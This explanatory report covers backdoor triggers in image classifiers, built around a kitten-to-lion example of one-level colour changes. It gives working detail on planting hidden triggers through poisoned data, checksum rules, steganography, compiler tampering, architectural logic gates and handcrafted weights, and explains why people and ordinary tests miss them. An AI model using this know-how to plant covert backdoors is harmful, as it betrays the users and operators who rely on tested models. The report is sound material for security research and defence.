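# Backdoor triggers hidden in tiny colour changes in images

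## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what happens in the kitten-to-lion example?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "kitten" or "lion". A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the classifier and that appears only when a picture contains a secret trigger. A classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures about as well as one without, but when the trigger is present, it gives the label the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2017, and the best-known early triggers were visible marks, such as a small square in a corner. The triggers described here are colour changes too small for a person to notice. In the example used throughout this report, a backdoored model labels a photograph of a kitten "lion" after somebody shifts a few of the photograph's pixels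 by a single step of colour.

### How a computer stores a picture

A digital photograph is a grid of small squares, called pixels, each with a single colour. A grey pixel needs one number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). A colour pixel needs three such numbers, for its amounts of red, green and blue. The classifier receives only these numbers. A colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high, the example in Li, Adeli and colleagues' Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (2026), contains 800 × 600 × 3 = 1,440,000 of them.

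The scale stops at 255 because computers usually store each value in eight binary digits, or bits, which allow 256 combinations. In eight bits, 182 is written 10110110. The first digit is worth 128 and the last, called the lowest bit, is worth 1, so flipping the lowest bit turns 182 into 183. This is the smallest colour change an eight-bit file can hold, and it is far too small for people to see in a few scattered pixels.

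### From numbers to a label

The classifier first puts the image's numbers in one long row. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives the row's length as m = c × h × w, the number of colour channels times the height times the width. The network has one input for each number in the row and one output for each label. It calculates the outputs using weights, which are numbers that set how much each input counts towards each label.

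The Stanford lecture gives a small example in which a classifier labels a picture as a cat, dog or ship. The picture has four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. To score "cat", the classifier multiplies these values by the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 respectively, adds up the products, and adds a constant of 1.1, which gives −96.8. Other weights give "dog" a score of 437.9 and "ship" a score of about 61. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, which is "dog".

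Lowering the second pixel by one level, from 231 to 230, reduces the dog score by 1.3 and raises the cat score by 0.5, which narrows the gap between them from 534.7 to 532.9. The label doesn't change. We wouldn't expect an ordinary classifier to give one colour level in one pixel any special importance, so a label that flips after such a change needs an explanation.

Modern networks stack many layers of this arithmetic, with a simple non-linear step between them, but they usually end the same way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives the final label as F(x) = arg max f(x), where x is the picture, f(x) is the list of scores, and "arg max" picks the label with the highest score.

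Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. The procedure uses a loss function, a formula that gives a large number when the scores for a picture are far from its label and a small number when they are close. It looks for the weights that minimise the sum of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all training pictures, where L is the loss, xᵢ a picture, f(xᵢ) its scores and yᵢ its label. The engineers then test the model on pictures left out of training.

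That sum doesn't depend on where a picture came from or whether its label is correct. If an attacker slips in pictures that contain a trigger and carry the label "lion", the sum gains extra terms, and training lowers those along with the rest. Guo and colleagues split the loss into one sum over the clean pictures and one over the poisoned ones. The model learns to classify normally from the clean pictures and picks up the planted behaviour from the poisoned ones.

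### Triggers, target labels and three measurements

The trigger is the change to an input that activates the backdoor, and the target label is the label the attacker wants the model to give, in this case "lion". Some writers call a backdoor a "trojan", but *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, uses "backdoor" because it is more common.

Researchers describe how well an attack works with three fractions:

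- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model labels correctly. The attacker wants it to match that of an honest model, because a visible drop would put the user on guard.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues leave pictures of the target class out of this count, since a lion that the model labels "lion" is no evidence of a backdoor.
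- Poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered. It applies only when the attack goes through the training data.

*BadNets* (2017) tested visible triggers on handwritten digits. The backdoored network gave more than 99% of the triggered digits the label that the attacker intended. The attack succeeded with only 10% of the training images poisoned. Poisoning more of them made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on clean digits.

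The attack in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) required much less of the attacker, who altered only the data and left the training to the user. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. With 250 poisoned pictures, the model gave the target label to close to 90% of triggered test pictures and lost no accuracy on clean ones. Those 250 pictures were 5% of one class but only about 0.5% of the whole collection, and published poisoning rates are hard to compare unless it is clear which percentage is meant. The triggers were small marks that could pass for part of the scene, such as a brown pixel that looked like dirt on a car.

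High clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back, finds it accurate, and starts using it. But the company has built in a backdoor, and can now sell customers advice on how to guarantee approval by altering a few bits of an application, such as the lowest bits of the amount requested. The bank's tests almost certainly did not include an application altered in that way.

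### The kitten and the lion

The running example applies the same idea to a photograph of a kitten. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image has 150,528 colour values.

The attacker has chosen 12 pixel positions, the same for every picture, and a secret string of 36 binary digits, one for each colour value at those positions. To apply the trigger, the attacker sets the lowest bit of each value to the matching digit. If the digit is 1, for example, a red value of 182 becomes 183, while a value of 183 stays the same.

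In most photographs the lowest bits are close to random, so about half of the 36 already match the string. The other 18 or so values each change by one level, up or down. The exact number depends on the photograph, but will usually be between 12 and 24. The remaining 150,510 or so values stay the same.

The model labels the original photograph "kitten" and the altered copy "lion". The same 36 bits would also make it label a picture of a teapot "lion", because the backdoor responds to the trigger, not the animal. The backdoor could detect the trigger with an exact test on the stored values, in effect a checksum.

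All of these numbers are illustrative. They describe a possible trigger, and they are not measurements from an experiment.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Invisible changes to an image can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. An input altered to do this is called an adversarial example, and it exploits a weakness that is present even after honest training. An attacker who can see the model's weights can calculate how to nudge each pixel to raise the score for "lion", then repeat the step until "lion" has the highest score. An attacker who can't see the weights can submit pictures and watch the labels that come back. Recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 tries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

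To plant a backdoor, an attacker must first tamper with the model or its training. The attacker must later get a picture containing the trigger in front of the finished model, but no longer has to search for a weakness in it. In the kitten example, the 12 positions and the 36 digits are fixed before the photograph exists.

A pattern that fools a model on many pictures may be an adversarial change rather than a backdoor trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" perturbations, single faint patterns that cause errors when added to most pictures. These work on honestly trained models and even carry over from one network design to another. Testing the pattern on an honestly trained model is more informative. A universal perturbation may well fool that model too, whereas the kitten trigger would almost certainly leave its label at "kitten", because the model was never trained to respond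 to those 18 one-level shifts at arbitrary positions.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe further differences between natural adversarial examples and the backdoors they construct mathematically. Exploiting their backdoors requires a secret key, whereas anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example. A training method that guaranteed a model free of adversarial examples would not protect against these backdoors either, because a dishonest trainer could deliver a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell from the guaranteed one.

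The backdoors also differ from natural adversarial examples in the size of the change they need. For an input of d numbers, natural adversarial examples need a change of roughly √d, while the backdoors need roughly d^ε, where ε can be a small number such as 0.1. If the input becomes 100 times larger, the change needed for a natural adversarial example grows tenfold, while the change needed for a backdoor with ε = 0.1 grows by a factor of about 1.6. These growth rates leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate the change needed for a particular kitten photograph, but they make it plausible that a planted weakness can respond to a much fainter change than a natural one.

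Goldwasser and colleagues note that a triggered input can itself count as an adversarial example for the backdoored model. To avoid confusion, from here on the term refers only to inputs to models that nobody has tampered with.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker may have access to some of the training data, the whole training process, or the finished model's weights and code. These match three situations in the survey by Li and colleagues, in which a user downloads a dataset from a stranger, rents an outside platform to train a model, or takes a ready-made model from somebody else. With each situation, the attacker can do more and the user can do less.

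A user who trains on a poisoned dataset still runs the whole process and can clean the data first. An outside training platform can secretly change the data and the training settings, but it must return a network with the structure the user ordered. Goldwasser and colleagues show that tampering with the random numbers used in training can be enough to plant a backdoor, at least in certain simple networks. Someone who supplies a finished model can change anything inside it, and another of their constructions adds a backdoor to an existing classifier without using its training data. The user still controls what happens to a picture before it reaches the supplied model.

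The kitten trigger is much easier to plant with access to the model's code, because the attacker can write the test for the 36 bits directly into it. If the attacker can only alter training pictures, ordinary training may not teach the model to detect a change of one colour level in 12 of 50,176 pixels.

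## Why can a person not see the change?

A classifier calculates with the stored numbers, so 182 and 183 are different inputs. A person looking at the kitten sees only the light a screen makes from those numbers, and doesn't notice small enough differences in that light. How small they must be depends partly on the colours, but a spot of colour is also harder to notice when it is tiny, and usually harder still when it sits in a busy texture such as fur.

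### The smallest difference people can see

Vision scientists use the terms "just-noticeable difference" and "discrimination threshold" for the smallest difference that a person can detect. People's success rate at telling two colours apart rises gradually as the difference between the colours grows, so the experimenter has to decide which rate counts as the threshold.

*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as the colour difference at which a person answers correctly two-thirds of the time. Eight participants saw three blob-shaped objects on a screen and picked the one whose colour differed slightly from the other two. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Each participant completed about 12,000 trials. The study used half of these to fit a model that predicts how well the person can tell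 apart any two colours of equal brightness, and the other half to check the model's predictions. Thresholds were smallest for colours close to the grey background, to which the participants' eyes had adapted, and grew as the colours became more vivid.

A standard formula called CIEDE2000 turns two colours into a single number for how different they look. It works out the differences in lightness (ΔL), vividness (ΔC) and hue (ΔH), then divides each by a factor (S) that allows for people's uneven sensitivity across the range of colours. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly for blues, the result is

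ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)²].

Hong and colleagues compared several colour-difference formulas with their measurements. The original 1976 formula fitted badly, while CIEDE2000 fitted much better. A difference of 2.5 units roughly matched the measured thresholds, although they chose that number to fit the overall scale of their data.

The formula roughly estimates how visible a change of one colour level is. Suppose a light grey pixel on a standard screen has the value 182 in all three colours. Raising only the red value to 183 produces a difference of about 0.5 units. The same step produces about 0.6 in blue and about 0.9 in green. In the worst case for the attacker, red and blue go up while green goes down, and the difference is about 1.7. All of these are below 2.5, a figure that comes from objects much larger than a pixel.

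### Fine detail and texture

People are also worse at seeing fine patterns of colour than fine patterns of light and dark. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) showed people faint patches of stripes, which were light and dark, red and green, or yellow and violet, and asked which quarter of the screen each patch was in. In moderate and bright light, people were most sensitive to light and dark stripes at one or two pairs of stripes per degree of the visual field (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). For the coloured stripes, sensitivity was highest at half a pair per degree, the coarsest setting in the main experiment, and fell as the stripes became finer.

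A person cannot see the change because of how the eye combines signals from its cones, the light-sensitive cells that make colour vision possible. According to the review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, the brightness system adds the outputs of different cones, so only the spacing between neighbouring cones, whatever their type, limits the detail it can detect. The colour system subtracts the output of one cone type from that of another, so the detail it detects should be much coarser.

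A single pixel is narrower than any stripe in the stripe experiment. The display had 165 pixels per degree of visual angle, so even the narrowest stripes, at six pairs per degree, were nearly 14 pixels wide. Viewers were also more sensitive to larger patches, which makes a change to an isolated pixel hard to see.

Changing a colour value by one level also changes brightness, but only slightly. Under the best conditions, people could reliably detect light and dark stripes with a contrast of 2% to 3%. Stripes alternating between the greys 182 and 183 have a contrast of about 0.6%. This comparison holds only for the lighter parts of a picture, because one level is a larger fraction of the light in very dark parts.

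A change of one colour level can be visible in a large, smooth area such as a clear sky, where the border between two neighbouring levels can show up as a faint band. Wuerger and colleagues had to guard against this because their equipment took eight-bit signals, so they used special techniques to produce the equivalent of ten bits per colour. The kitten trigger avoids this because it changes scattered pixels and creates no long edges.

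Texture gives further cover, an effect known as masking. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier experiments in the relation

a ∝ L × C × S,

where a is the strength a faint pattern needs before people can detect it, L is the brightness of the background, C is the background's contrast, and S is how closely its mix of coarse and fine detail resembles the pattern's. If the contrast of the background doubles, the pattern must be twice as strong. A kitten's fur has plenty of contrast and fine detail, so it should hide a faint speckle better than a plain wall would.

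Masking does not always hide a pattern, however. In the experiments in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, shifting a pattern's alignment with the background could make it either easy to see or undetectable. Zhang and colleagues found both masking and a similar effect of alignment in their own tests.

People who design triggers use these limits. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a black patch is hard to see in a nearly black part of a picture, and that people notice changes in blue less than changes in other colours. The kitten trigger can't adapt to the picture in this way because its 12 positions are fixed in advance, so some may land on a plain background. This should matter little when the changes are only one level.

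### Measuring the change

Research on hidden triggers often relies on similarity scores instead of human viewers. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid triggers in the lowest bits of pixel values. They cited the eye's limited ability to notice such changes, and defined invisibility by two scores that a computer calculates from the pictures.

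The simplest measures are the number of values that changed and the largest change to any one of them. Mean squared error, or MSE, combines the number and size of the changes. It squares the change in each value and takes the average over all n values in the picture, including those that stayed the same:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Researchers usually convert this to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which they express in decibels (dB):

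PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Each additional 10 dB corresponds to an MSE ten times smaller.

In the kitten example, 18 values change by one level each, so the squared changes add up to 18. Dividing by 150,528 gives an MSE of about 0.00012, and the PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 0.00012), or about 87 dB. Suppose an attacker instead shifts every value in a 16-by-16-pixel patch of the photograph by 128 levels, half the scale. The patch contains 768 values, and each contributes 128² = 16,384 to the sum, so the MSE is about 83.6 and the PSNR about 29 dB.

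| Change to the kitten photograph | Values changed | Largest change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten trigger | 18 | 1 level | 0.00012 | 87 dB |
| Every value shifted by one level | 150,528 | 1 level | 1 | 48 dB |
| 16 by 16 patch | 768 | 128 levels | 83.6 | 29 dB |

Compared with published attacks, 87 dB is extremely high. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most other invisible backdoor attacks score between 26 and 34 dB. The patch in the table also falls within that range, although a block of that size and contrast is easy to see. PSNR depends only on the total squared change, so a strong change in 0.5% of the picture can score the same as a faint one spread over all of it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that measures based on summed change can favour small patches, while measures of the largest change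 penalise them.

Two other scores attempt to come closer to what people see. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures, usually in one small window at a time. *3S-Attack* (2025) gives the formula as

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average value in each picture, σ² is how much the values vary, σₓᵧ is how much the two pictures vary together, and the constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

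Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, uses a neural network trained to recognise images. The network processes both pictures, and LPIPS compares the numbers produced at each layer. According to *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), it squares the differences, weights them, averages them over all positions, and adds up the results from all the layers. Identical pictures score 0, and larger scores mean less similar pictures. The number of changes alone is not enough to calculate SSIM or LPIPS for the kitten, because both also depend on the rest of the photograph.

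A low LPIPS score doesn't prove that people will miss a trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) measured scores below 0.11 for three well-known kinds of trigger, including the visible patches of *BadNets*. It also counted scores of up to 0.29 as comfortably imperceptible, for changes of up to 32 levels per value. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether they can see a change of that size.

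### Tests on people

Wang, Zhai and Ma, in *BppAttack* (2022), argued that simple distance measures and SSIM don't match human vision, and based their trigger on research into what people fail to see. That research suggested that people are insensitive to small reductions in the number of colours in a picture. BppAttack cuts the usual 256 levels for each colour to 32, or five bits, by moving every value to the nearest level that remains:

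new value = round(old value × 31/255) × 255/31.

For a value of 182, the part in brackets is 22.1, which rounds to 22, and the new value is 181. The remaining levels are about eight apart, so rounding changes any value by at most about four.

Rounding alone can leave visible bands in smooth areas. BppAttack therefore adds dithering, an old printing and display technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, so that the average colour of a small area stays about the same. The trigger is a slightly coarser set of colours over the whole picture, so it has no shape or location for a viewer to look for. It worked on more than 99% of triggered pictures in the main tests.

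Wang and colleagues tested whether people could see the colour change. They took 25 pictures of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the 50 together. Forty people, who had first learned how the attack worked, judged whether each picture was altered. They were wrong 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the same test, they were wrong only 5.0% of the time about a visible patch, and 30.9% of the time about a trigger called WaNet that slightly warps the picture. They were evidently paying attention and could spot more visible changes. But traffic-sign pictures in this line of research are typically only 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with large photographs.

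In a February 2026 study that included larger pictures, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues looked at what happens when engineers add AI-generated pictures to a small training set. Their trigger acts inside the image generator, which produces a subtly different picture. The researchers showed 20 participants groups of five pictures, told them what backdoor triggers typically look like, and asked them to find the one altered picture in each group. They used 200 groups for each of three image collections.

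The participants picked the wrong picture 80.78% of the time for a collection of small images, 80.43% for larger ones, and 79.45% for photographs of cars. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. These results are good evidence that a person checking a training set by eye would miss this trigger. They are somewhat weaker evidence for ordinary photographs because, as Xiang and colleagues note, generated pictures contain flaws of their own that make a trigger harder to identify.

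Neither study tested changes to a few lowest bits, but both triggers alter much more of the picture than the kitten trigger does, and people still did no better than chance. They would probably do no better with 18 scattered changes of one level.

### Zoom, screens and the original picture

Whether a colour change is imperceptible depends on how a person looks at it. Hong and colleagues stress that thresholds vary with the task, the size and timing of what is on the screen, and what the eyes have adapted to. Results from one set of conditions may not apply to another.

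A viewer would probably still miss the change after zooming in, unless the screen or an image editor also exaggerated the contrast. On the display in the stripe experiment, a single pixel enlarged 40 times would be about a quarter of a degree across, which is large enough for the eye to make out. But the difference in colour would stay the same, at roughly 0.5 to 1.7 CIEDE2000 units for the light grey pixel.

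Having the original makes a bigger difference. A viewer who flips between perfectly aligned copies of the original and altered images can watch for flicker, which is much easier than searching one picture for something odd. Zhang and colleagues observe that people in natural conditions typically don't get to compare the same image with and without the thing they are looking for. In the kitten example, the person using the classifier would normally have only the altered photograph. Anyone with both files could find every changed value by subtracting one from the other, without relying on eyesight. The claim that a trigger is imperceptible therefore applies only to people under particular viewing conditions, not to software.

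### Can a change sway people who don't notice it?

In experiments at Google DeepMind, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that very small changes to a picture can influence people's choices, which raises a more awkward objection. Their paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, studied adversarial examples, not backdoors. In one experiment, they started with a picture of, say, an omelette and made two altered versions, one adjusted so that neural networks would lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants saw both versions side by side for as long as they liked and had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

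If the changes had no effect on people, participants would choose each version half the time. When no value had moved by more than two levels, they chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to create the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but, with 389 participants, unlikely to be chance. It grew as the changes became larger, up to 16 levels. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain the result, because participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when asked different questions.

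These results don't show that people noticed the changes. Participants chose between two altered versions of a picture, so even a very weak influence could affect their choice. They didn't have to say whether a picture was altered, or find the altered one among untouched pictures. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A just-noticeable difference is a point on a gradual curve, and a signal well below it can still change a few choices in a hundred. The experiments do rule out the strongest reading of "imperceptible", that a two-level change has no effect on people at all.

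Earlier work gives some reason for caution about how general the effect is. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. The later DeepMind experiments used subtler changes and different controls, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

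The kitten trigger is much less likely to influence people in this way. DeepMind's changes could affect every value in a picture, and a computer had shaped them to suggest a particular object. The kitten trigger shifts about 18 values by one level each to match a string of digits that has nothing to do with lions.

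## How can a model check for a change of one colour level?

A program can test whether two whole numbers are equal, and this test distinguishes 182 from 183 as reliably as 20 from 220. Changing one colour value by one level barely changes an ordinary classifier's scores, but an attacker who can add an exact comparison to the model can make it decide the label regardless of those scores.

### The rule

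For the kitten trigger, the rule has four steps:

1. Read the 36 colour values at the 12 secret positions.
2. Take the lowest bit of each value. It is 0 if the value is even and 1 if it is odd.
3. Compare these 36 digits with the secret string.
4. If all 36 match, answer "lion". If not, pass the picture to the normal classifier and give its answer.

One of the 12 pixels might look like this:

| Colour | Original value | Lowest bit | Secret digit | Value after the trigger |
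|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 182 | 0 | 1 | 183 |
| Green | 147 | 1 | 1 | 147 |
| Blue | 121 | 1 | 0 | 120 |

The original photograph fails the test because some of its digits are wrong. Even one wrong digit out of 36 would make it fail. Large changes have no special effect. For example, adding 200 to a value leaves its lowest bit unchanged because 200 is even.

The normal classifier still handles every picture that fails the test, and it can keep the weights it learned from clean training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore stays the same unless some of them pass the test by accident.

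### How often would an unrelated picture pass?

Suppose the lowest bits of an unrelated photograph behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Each has a one-in-two chance of matching its secret digit, so the chance that all 36 match is

(1/2)³⁶ = 1/68,719,476,736,

or about 1 in 69 billion. A user who tests the model on 50,000 ordinary pictures has roughly a 1 in 1.4 million chance of setting off the backdoor even once. A service that classifies a million pictures a day would go about 188 years, on average, between false alarms.

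A short test would be far easier to notice. For instance, an attacker could make the model count the ones among the chosen lowest bits and answer "lion" whenever the total is odd. About half of all pictures would pass this parity test, so the model would call about half of the user's test pictures lions. Each further independent test halves the share that passes, but about 49 of the 50,000 pictures would still pass ten tests.

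Lowest bits aren't always random. In an overexposed area, every value is 255, so every lowest bit is 1. A graphic in a single colour has the same three values at all 12 positions, so it can produce only eight different strings of 36 digits. Heavy processing can also leave a pattern. If an editing program brightens a dark picture by doubling every value, every value becomes even and every lowest bit becomes 0.

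The effect of overexposed pictures on false alarms depends on the secret string. If the string consisted of 36 ones, the model would answer "lion" for every picture that was overexposed at the 12 positions. With an irregular string, these pictures would never match, and false alarms would be even rarer than calculated.

### The checksum construction

Goldwasser and colleagues choose the secret string at random, so they don't need to assume anything about the pictures. A random string of n digits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching the digits produced by any given picture, including an overexposed one. However, overexposed photographs tend to produce the same digits, so they would all match the string or all fail to.

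Their construction takes any neural network N and turns it into a network N′ that gives the same answer on almost every input. It divides the input numbers into n groups of nearly equal size, and turns each number into a binary digit, 1 if it is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The check is

h(x) = 1 if parity(group i) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and 0 otherwise,

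where x is the input and vᵢ is the i-th digit of the secret string.

Changing the sign of any one number reverses the parity of its group. An attacker can therefore make any input pass by changing at most one number per group, or n in total. The classifier in this construction has only two possible answers, and the sign of one further input number determines which one N′ gives. A switch at the end outputs N(x) if h(x) is 0 and the attacker's choice if h(x) is 1. The attacker needs to change at most n + 1 numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2,048 as a typical size for n, for much longer inputs.

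For an eight-bit photograph, the check could use the lowest bits instead of signs. If the kitten image's 150,528 values were split into 36 groups, each group would contain about 4,181 values. About 18 groups would start with the wrong parity, and changing one value in each by one level would correct them. The kitten trigger instead uses 36 fixed values, which makes it less fragile, because in the grouped version a single stray change anywhere in the picture would make the check fail.

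Ordinary testing misses a long check because inputs that pass it almost never turn up by chance, which is also why the bank's tests missed the altered loan applications. A deliberate search is hopeless unless the tester somehow knows which positions the check uses. A tester who knew the kitten trigger's 12 positions could try all 69 billion strings in a little over two years at 1,000 pictures a second, and each extra digit in the string would double that time.

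The checksum has two weaknesses. Anyone who examines the network's structure can find the check, and anyone who learns the rule can use it on new pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues add that someone with a large enough set of triggered pictures could work out the rule without ever seeing the network.

About 20 such pictures would be enough for the kitten trigger. The 36 secret digits are the same in all of them. At any other value, the lowest bits of 20 unrelated photographs have a 1 in 524,288 chance of all agreeing. There are 150,492 other values, so on average fewer than one would agree by chance, and almost all the bits that stayed constant would belong to the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this kind of copying by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, which a model can verify without containing the secret needed to produce one.

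### A hidden message for the classifier

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a holiday photograph. In the classic digital method, the sender writes the message in binary and stores one digit in the lowest bit of each colour value. The kitten photograph has room for 150,528 digits. At eight digits per letter, that is 18,816 letters, or several pages of text. The recipient recovers the message by reading the lowest bits in an agreed order.

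The kitten trigger uses the same method to store 36 digits, which is too few for five letters. The digits don't have to mean anything, because they work like a password. In ordinary steganography the sender and the recipient both know about the message, but here the classifier detects it without the knowledge of the person who runs the classifier.

A hidden message can also carry information for the backdoor to use. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, stored a message and its digital signature in the lowest bits of pictures, and paired a standard classifier with a program that read them. Each message included the picture's correct label so the program could give a different one. Accuracy on triggered pictures fell from about 92% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it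 fell from about 80% to 1%.

When the researchers stored the message at the wrong positions, accuracy was the same as for the clean model, and a single wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working. Reading the message took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification with the longer of the two signature types they tried. A 36-digit string would be much quicker to read, but like their attack, it would need the stored pixel values to reach the model unprocessed.

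### In the code around the model

The test is easiest to add to the program that loads a picture and runs the classifier, where it needs only a few lines of code. Anyone who reads the program carefully could find those lines.

An attacker can also add the test later, through the compiler, the software that translates a finished model into instructions for a particular device. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) did this with a widely used compiler, in a demonstration that closely matches the kitten example. The backdoored model labelled a photograph of a cat "lion, king of beasts" because of a pattern in a 10-by-10-pixel patch on the cat's front left foot. The data, weights and architecture contained no backdoor, because the compiler added it afterwards.

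A secret string of 300 digits determines whether each colour value in the patch equals the patch's average for that colour or differs from it by one level. A random guess at the string has about a 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ chance of being right. Some values can differ from the original photograph by more than one level, because the attacker first replaces the patch with nearly uniform colour. Clifford and colleagues chose an area of low contrast, where the change is hard to see.

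The test only checks which values in the patch equal a common base colour. It accepts any base colour, and a visible, high-contrast version of the pattern also triggered the same model. ImpNet succeeded on every triggered input and had no effect on clean ones, as an exact test should if the pixel values arrive unchanged.

### In the architecture

Engineers choose a network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, before training sets the weights. They often copy an architecture from the internet and train it on their own data. Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor in the weights, but a backdoor in the architecture can remain.

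The earliest example, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), responds to a visible checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. A connection carries the original picture past most of the network to a detector near the end. The detector needs this direct path because the layers in between transform the picture using weights that the attacker can't predict. When the detector finds the checkerboard, it adds large numbers to the network's internal calculation, which disrupts everything that follows.

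In their test on CIFAR-10, the model was 80.2% accurate on clean pictures and 10.0% accurate on triggered ones, the same as guessing. The backdoor also survived when they erased the weights and retrained the network to recognise celebrities' faces. In their examples, the checkerboard made the model identify everybody as Will Smith. But the attacker could not choose that label in advance, so this design would not reliably make a model label a kitten as a lion.

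Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed this limitation. They built logic gates out of standard network operations that have no weights, so training cannot change them. One of these, a NAND gate, takes two binary digits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise:

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)),

where "sign" gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. Engineers can build any yes-or-no test from NAND gates alone, and that includes comparing 36 digits with a secret string. The output of the test can then raise the score of whichever label the attacker wants.

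Langford and colleagues built 12 types of architectural backdoor, some of which let the attacker choose the label. In their CIFAR-10 tests, all 12 worked on every triggered picture without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. The trigger was again a checkerboard. The detector never reacted to the training pictures, so a backdoored network and an ordinary one that started from the same random numbers ended up with identical weights. The typical backdoor needed about nine extra lines of code. In a user study, machine-learning developers recognised the suspicious components as backdoors only 37% of the time.

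According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), cleaning the training data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning the model will not by itself remove this kind of backdoor. Someone has to find and remove the extra components.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) combines an architectural backdoor with colour changes of at most one level. Image software usually rescales colour values from the 0 to 255 range to fractions between 0 and 1 before they enter a network. The added component multiplies these fractions by a large number, rounds the results and counts how many are even. If the count passes a threshold, it adds a large number near the end of the network. To apply the trigger, the attacker moves colour values up or down by one level until nearly all the rounded results are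 even.

One model was 81% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adding the trigger to all the test pictures in one of the ten classes reduced its accuracy to 73%, and adding it to five classes reduced it to 41%. These figures are almost exactly what one would expect if the model got every triggered picture wrong and the others were unaffected. The altered pictures had a PSNR above 50 dB, compared with 87 dB for the kitten trigger, which changes far fewer values.

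The result shows that a component inside a network can detect one-level changes. Unlike the kitten's trigger, this one spoils the model's answer without selecting a particular label, and it has no secret string. Pure black and pure white both produce even numbers under this rule. In one example, Ma and colleagues set the threshold at nine-tenths of the values, so a nearly blank white page could set off the backdoor by accident.

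### In the weights

An attacker can also leave the architecture alone and set some of the weights by hand. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin looked for neurons (the network's small calculating units) that contributed little to its normal answers. They adjusted the weights so that these neurons reacted strongly to the trigger, then connected them to the target label. This required no poisoned training pictures. The backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered pictures across four image collections, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by no more than about 3%.

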